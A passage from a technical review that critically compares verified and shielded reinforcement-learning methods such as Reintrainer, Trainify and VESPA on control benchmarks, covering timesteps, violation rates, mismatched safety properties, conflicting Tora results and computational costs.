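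| Benchmark | Timesteps, Reintrainer | Timesteps, Trainify | Timesteps, baseline | Break-even with Trainify | Break-even with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 100,000 | 630,000 | 120,000 | 0.8 ms | 34 ms |
| Cartpole | 75,000 | 180,000 | 40,000 | 0.4 ms | never |
| Pendulum | 17,000 | 800,000 | 5,000 | always ahead | never |
| B1 | 38,000 | 77,000 | 38,000 | always ahead | never |
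| B2 | 48,000 | 14,000 | 24,000 | never | never |
| Tora, 3 layers of 100 | 9,600 | 140,000 | 9,600 | always ahead | never |
| Tora, 3 layers of 200 | 9,600 | 150,000 | 9,600 | always ahead | never |

With the baseline's settings, Trainify used 1.3 million timesteps on mountain car and 280,000 on cartpole. Against these runs, Reintrainer took less total time on mountain car however long each timestep took. On cartpole, the two took the same total time if each timestep took 0.2 milliseconds.

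If a real timestep takes 0.2 seconds longer than a simulated one, the mountain car runs would take about 5.8 hours with Reintrainer, 6.7 with ordinary training and 35 with Trainify. Yang and colleagues conclude that Reintrainer has an advantage where actions are costly. Their figures support this against Trainify on every task except B2, but against ordinary training only on mountain car. On cartpole, the pendulum and B2, Reintrainer used more time and more timesteps than ordinary training, so adding time to each timestep only increases its disadvantage.

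The 34-millisecond figure is also imprecise, because the paper rounds timesteps to two significant figures. The saving on mountain car could be anywhere from 10,000 to 30,000 timesteps, which would put the break-even time per timestep between 23 and 68 milliseconds.

A faster verifier would also lower the break-even point. At the baseline's speed, 100,000 timesteps of mountain car take about 164 seconds, which leaves roughly 714 of Reintrainer's 878 seconds for verification and analysis. If newer tools did that work ten times as fast, Reintrainer would break even with the baseline at about 2 milliseconds. On the other tasks, faster verification would narrow the gap in computing time, but Reintrainer would still save no timesteps.

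### Violations per timestep

The next table gives violations during training, with the number per 1,000 timesteps in brackets.

| Benchmark | Reintrainer | Trainify, original settings | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 96 (0.96) | 668 (1.06) | 117 (0.98) |
| Cartpole | 15 (0.20) | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 400 (23.5) | 27 (0.03) | 68 (13.6) |
| B1 | 256 (6.7) | 361 (4.7) | 160 (4.2) |
| B2 | 128 (2.7) | 67 (4.8) | 64 (2.7) |
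| Tora, both networks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reintrainer had fewer violations than the baseline on mountain car almost entirely because its training was shorter, although Yang and colleagues cite this benchmark as evidence that it reduces violations when they are frequent. It had 96 violations in 100,000 timesteps, and the baseline's rate would have produced about 98. Shorter training also explains most of its lead over Trainify, which would have had about 605 violations in its 630,000 timesteps even at Reintrainer's rate. Trainify's rate was clearly higher only with the baseline's settings, at 1.3 per 1,000 timesteps.

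On the pendulum, Reintrainer had 400 violations, nearly six times as many as the baseline. Yang and colleagues call this acceptable because the property is meant to bring the pendulum closer to upright, and the violations help the final policy satisfy it. Part of the increase may arise because the property limits torque only when the pendulum is nearly upright and moving slowly, so an agent that often gets it there has more chances to violate the property. Trainify's final policies earned much lower rewards, so its low count may partly reflect fewer such chances. Dividing each count by the number of timesteps spent near upright would account for this difference, but the paper does not report that number.

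The 15 cartpole violations may not have happened in the environment. Yang and colleagues mention the counterexamples that Reintrainer generates when they discuss these violations. If the 15 are generated states, they did no harm, and Reintrainer was as safe as the other methods on this task.

B1 and B2 raise a different problem because they test liveness properties. An agent violates "eventually reaches the target" only by never arriving, and the paper doesn't explain at what point an agent counted as never arriving. The counts for Reintrainer and the baseline on these two tasks are all multiples of 32, while Trainify's are not, so the programs may have counted violations differently. On B2, Reintrainer had twice as many violations as the baseline but also trained for twice as long, so their violation rates were exactly the same.

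On Tora, no agent violated the property during training, but only Reintrainer's networks were proved to satisfy it. Because there were no actual violations to penalise, the improvement must have come from the generated counterexamples, from the bonuses Reintrainer can give for satisfying a property, or from chance.

### How much a single run can vary

König and colleagues' results for VESPA give an idea of how much the timesteps needed can vary by chance. In their 60 runs on mountain car, 20 reached a full proof after one round of 100,000 added timesteps, 16 after two rounds and 17 after three to five. The other seven had no proof after 500,000. Some of this variation comes from the 12 different starting policies, and the task and property differ from Reintrainer's. Still, Reintrainer's lead of 20,000 timesteps over ordinary training on mountain car comes from one run and is small by comparison.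 A second run of each method could easily reverse the order, and mountain car is the only case in which Reintrainer saves timesteps over ordinary training. Trainify's 800,000 timesteps on the pendulum, 47 times Reintrainer's total, are much harder to attribute to chance.

The 5,000 timesteps printed for the baseline on the pendulum cannot be right. Yang and colleagues used the same settings for Reintrainer and the baseline, with learning set to start after 10,000 timesteps, so an agent that stopped at 5,000 would never have updated its network. But the baseline's final policy earned an average reward of −143, which suggests it had learned, because a pendulum hanging straight down loses that much in 15 timesteps. The run also took 150 seconds. Over 5,000 timesteps, that is 30 milliseconds per timestep, compared with 5 or less for the other baselines, which is hard to explain if the network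 was not learning.

The paper may have counted only the timesteps after learning began. The baseline's total would then be 15,000 timesteps, and its violation rate would drop from 13.6 to 4.5 per 1,000. Reintrainer would have used 2,000 more timesteps than the baseline instead of 12,000 more. It would still have needed more time and more timesteps, so the conclusion about break-even would not change.

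### Different properties under the same benchmark names

Two papers that report a verified mountain car policy have usually proved different things. The table compares the properties used with four methods.

| Benchmark | REVEL, 2020 | Trainify, 2022 | Reintrainer, 2024 | VESPA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | never goes over the left-hand crest | eventually passes 0.45; is faster than 0.02 near position 0.2 | does not accelerate left while moving right fast at the bottom | reaches 0.45 within 200 timesteps |
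| Cartpole | not tested | cart and pole stay within limits for n timesteps | pushes right when the cart is near the left edge and the pole is falling right | cart and pole stay within limits for 200 timesteps |
| Pendulum | angular velocity stays within a limit | angle stays within 90 degrees of upright | torque is at most 1 near upright | not tested |
| Tora | not tested | cart position and arm angle stay within 1.5 for n timesteps | cart position and arm angle always stay within 1.5 | not tested |

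The coasting mountain car that satisfies Reintrainer's property also satisfies the other safety properties in the first row, because it never gets near the left-hand crest or position 0.2. It fails only the two properties about reaching the goal. Conversely, Yang and colleagues' baseline failed Reintrainer's property even though it earned an average of −104, which means it usually reached the top in about 104 timesteps.

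The same pendulum behavior can satisfy one paper's safety property and violate another's. A pendulum hanging motionless satisfies REVEL's speed limit and Reintrainer's torque limit, but breaks Trainify's angle limit at every timestep. Krasowski and colleagues instead require the pendulum to stay inside a control invariant set around the upright position.

Violation counts depend just as much on the property. In Anderson and colleagues' experiments, DDPG broke REVEL's pendulum speed limit 0.9 times per 1,000 timesteps, and CPO broke it 99 times. In the Reintrainer study, DDPG violated a property on torque 13.6 times per 1,000 timesteps. Because the two DDPG figures count violations of different properties, they do not show that one training run was more dangerous than the other.

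On cartpole, Trainify and VESPA use nearly the same property, but Jin and colleagues do not state the value of n. Trainify's proof covered only a fifth of a second if n was 10, but if n was 200, it established something that was never proved with VESPA. The two methods also use different policies and verifiers, so the comparison would be rough even if n were known.

### Conflicting results on Tora

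Of these four benchmarks, only Tora has a property that both the Trainify and Reintrainer papers test, and they report opposite results. Jin and colleagues proved that the property holds for both of their Trainify networks and both baselines. Yang and colleagues trained networks of the same sizes with the Trainify paper's settings and report that all four violate it.

| | 2022 results | 2024 results |
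|---|---|---|
| Trainify's networks | proved | falsified |
| Baseline networks | proved | falsified |
| Limits on x1 and x3 | −1.5 to 1.5 | printed as "[1.50, 1.50]" |
| Horizon | n timesteps, with no value for n | "always", with no stated depth |
| Dynamics | no equations printed | derivatives printed as next-state rules |
| Verifier | Trainify's own for its networks, Verisig 2.0 for the baselines | Reinfier, which can use DNNV, Marabou or Verisig |
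| Observed violations | none in simulation | none during training |

The misprinted limits are unlikely to be the cause. Taken literally, they would require the cart to be at exactly 1.5 from the first timestep, although it starts near −0.76. Every network would then fail, but Reintrainer's passed.

The horizon matters much more. In the continuous equations, the arm can change the cart's distance from the origin, √(x1² + x2²), by at most 0.1 per time unit. This distance is at most 0.89 in Yang and colleagues' starting box, so the cart can't reach 1.5 in less than six time units, whatever the controller does. Until then only the arm's angle could break the property, but over a long horizon the cart's position could too. A network could therefore pass at one horizon and fail at a longer one, and both results could be correct.

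The result could also depend on the choice of timestep. With Euler steps of 0.5, each step multiplies the cart's distance from the origin by about 1.12, and the arm can offset at most 0.05 of that growth. Every controller would then break the cart's limit within 20 timesteps from the same starting box. Yang and colleagues' printed rules describe a third system, in which the arm's angle always equals the action from two timesteps earlier, so the limit on the arm becomes a limit on the network's output. Reintrainer's networks satisfied the property, so it must have been possible in whichever version Yang and colleagues used.

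Other results also suggest that the two studies ran different checks. The average reward on Tora is 50 in the first paper and −50 in the second. A single round of verification averaged 1,132 seconds in 2022, but Trainify's whole run on the smaller network took 716 seconds in 2024, on a machine with half as many processor cores. The later check must have been much smaller, unless the 716 seconds exclude verification.

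The verifiers could also disagree. Jin and colleagues record an inconclusive check as "unknown", but Yang and colleagues' table has only "proven" and "falsified", and their paper gives no counterexample for Tora. Yang and colleagues also report that Trainify's code checks properties with hard-coded conditions instead of reading the logical formulas, which makes it harder to be sure what Trainify proved. That criticism does not apply to the 2022 baselines, because Verisig 2.0 verified those.

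Finally, the networks differ. Training is partly random, so two networks with the same size and settings can behave differently. This seems to have happened on B2, where the 2022 baseline missed the target in simulation 27 times and a baseline of the same size passed verification in 2024. Settling the matter would require running both verifiers on the same saved Tora network, with the same starting box, timestep and horizon, and replaying any counterexample.

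### Where each method spends its time

The total time for a training run is roughly

before + N·(c + q) + R·v + after

where N is the number of timesteps, c is the time each one takes in the environment and q is the time to check its action. R is the number of rounds and v the verification time per round. "Before" and "after" cover work outside training. Each family of methods puts most of its computation into a different term.

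| Main cost | Methods | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | shields computed from a model | the number of states |
| At each timestep | projection, masking, simulation of a backup policy | the number of timesteps, including those after training |
| Between rounds | REVEL, VELM, Trainify, Reintrainer | the number of rounds and the difficulty of each proof |
| In network updates and between rounds | VSRL | the horizon and the number of cells |
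| After the original training | VESPA, ReachECO | the number of failures and how far back they begin |

Designers can reuse work done before training. Brorholt and colleagues' shield took 41 hours to build, but it would add only about two hours per run if someone trained 20 agents with it, for example to tune a penalty. However, Krasowski and colleagues note that building a shield like Alshiekh and colleagues' takes time exponential in the number of discrete states. The computation needed to check actions during training grows only linearly with the number of states, but exponentially with the length of the safety formula.

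Checks at each timestep avoid listing every state, but they have to finish before the next action is due. The difficulty of projection depends on how the designer expresses safety. A control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. With such a function, the shield solves a small quadratic program if the action enters the system's equations linearly, as it does in B1, B2, Tora and the pendulum. However, Krasowski and colleagues say that these functions are hard to find, especially when obstacles move. Model predictive control instead searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a known safe set. If it finds none, the machine continues with the previous sequence as a backup.

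Verification between rounds does not slow the agent's reactions, because the machine can wait while the verifier runs. REVEL's shield updates take about 27 milliseconds per timestep on mountain car and 1 millisecond on the pendulum, averaged over training. For a machine that acts every 0.2 seconds, even the mountain car updates add only 13% to the time per step, but in a fast simulator the same updates take up most of the run. VELM's rounds are short, but *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that VELM depends on symbolic regression finding workable formulas, which may limit it in large or highly random environments.

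VSRL also verifies between rounds, and it runs a full check over the whole horizon before accepting a controller. It must also compute bounds during the network updates, because the bounds are part of the training loss, and this takes a lot of GPU memory. To save memory, Wu and colleagues verify incrementally and group the cells that came close to failing into ranges of timesteps, so that the loss needs fewer chains of networks. They did not test VSRL on any of the six benchmarks, so its costs can't be compared directly with Reintrainer's or Trainify's.

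VESPA's verification comes after a policy has trained, so a designer needs to run it only when the policy looks worth keeping. But the original training can also take many timesteps. On cartpole it took 50 million, about 45 times as many as VESPA could add afterwards and more than 600 times as many as Reintrainer's whole run.

A shield also adds computation after training, and in Corsi and colleagues' navigation task it made episodes take more than 30 times as long to compute. Trainify's policies add much less, because they only have to search for the box that contains the current state. VSRL selects a controller once at the start of each episode, and Reintrainer's networks run at the same speed as ordinary ones.
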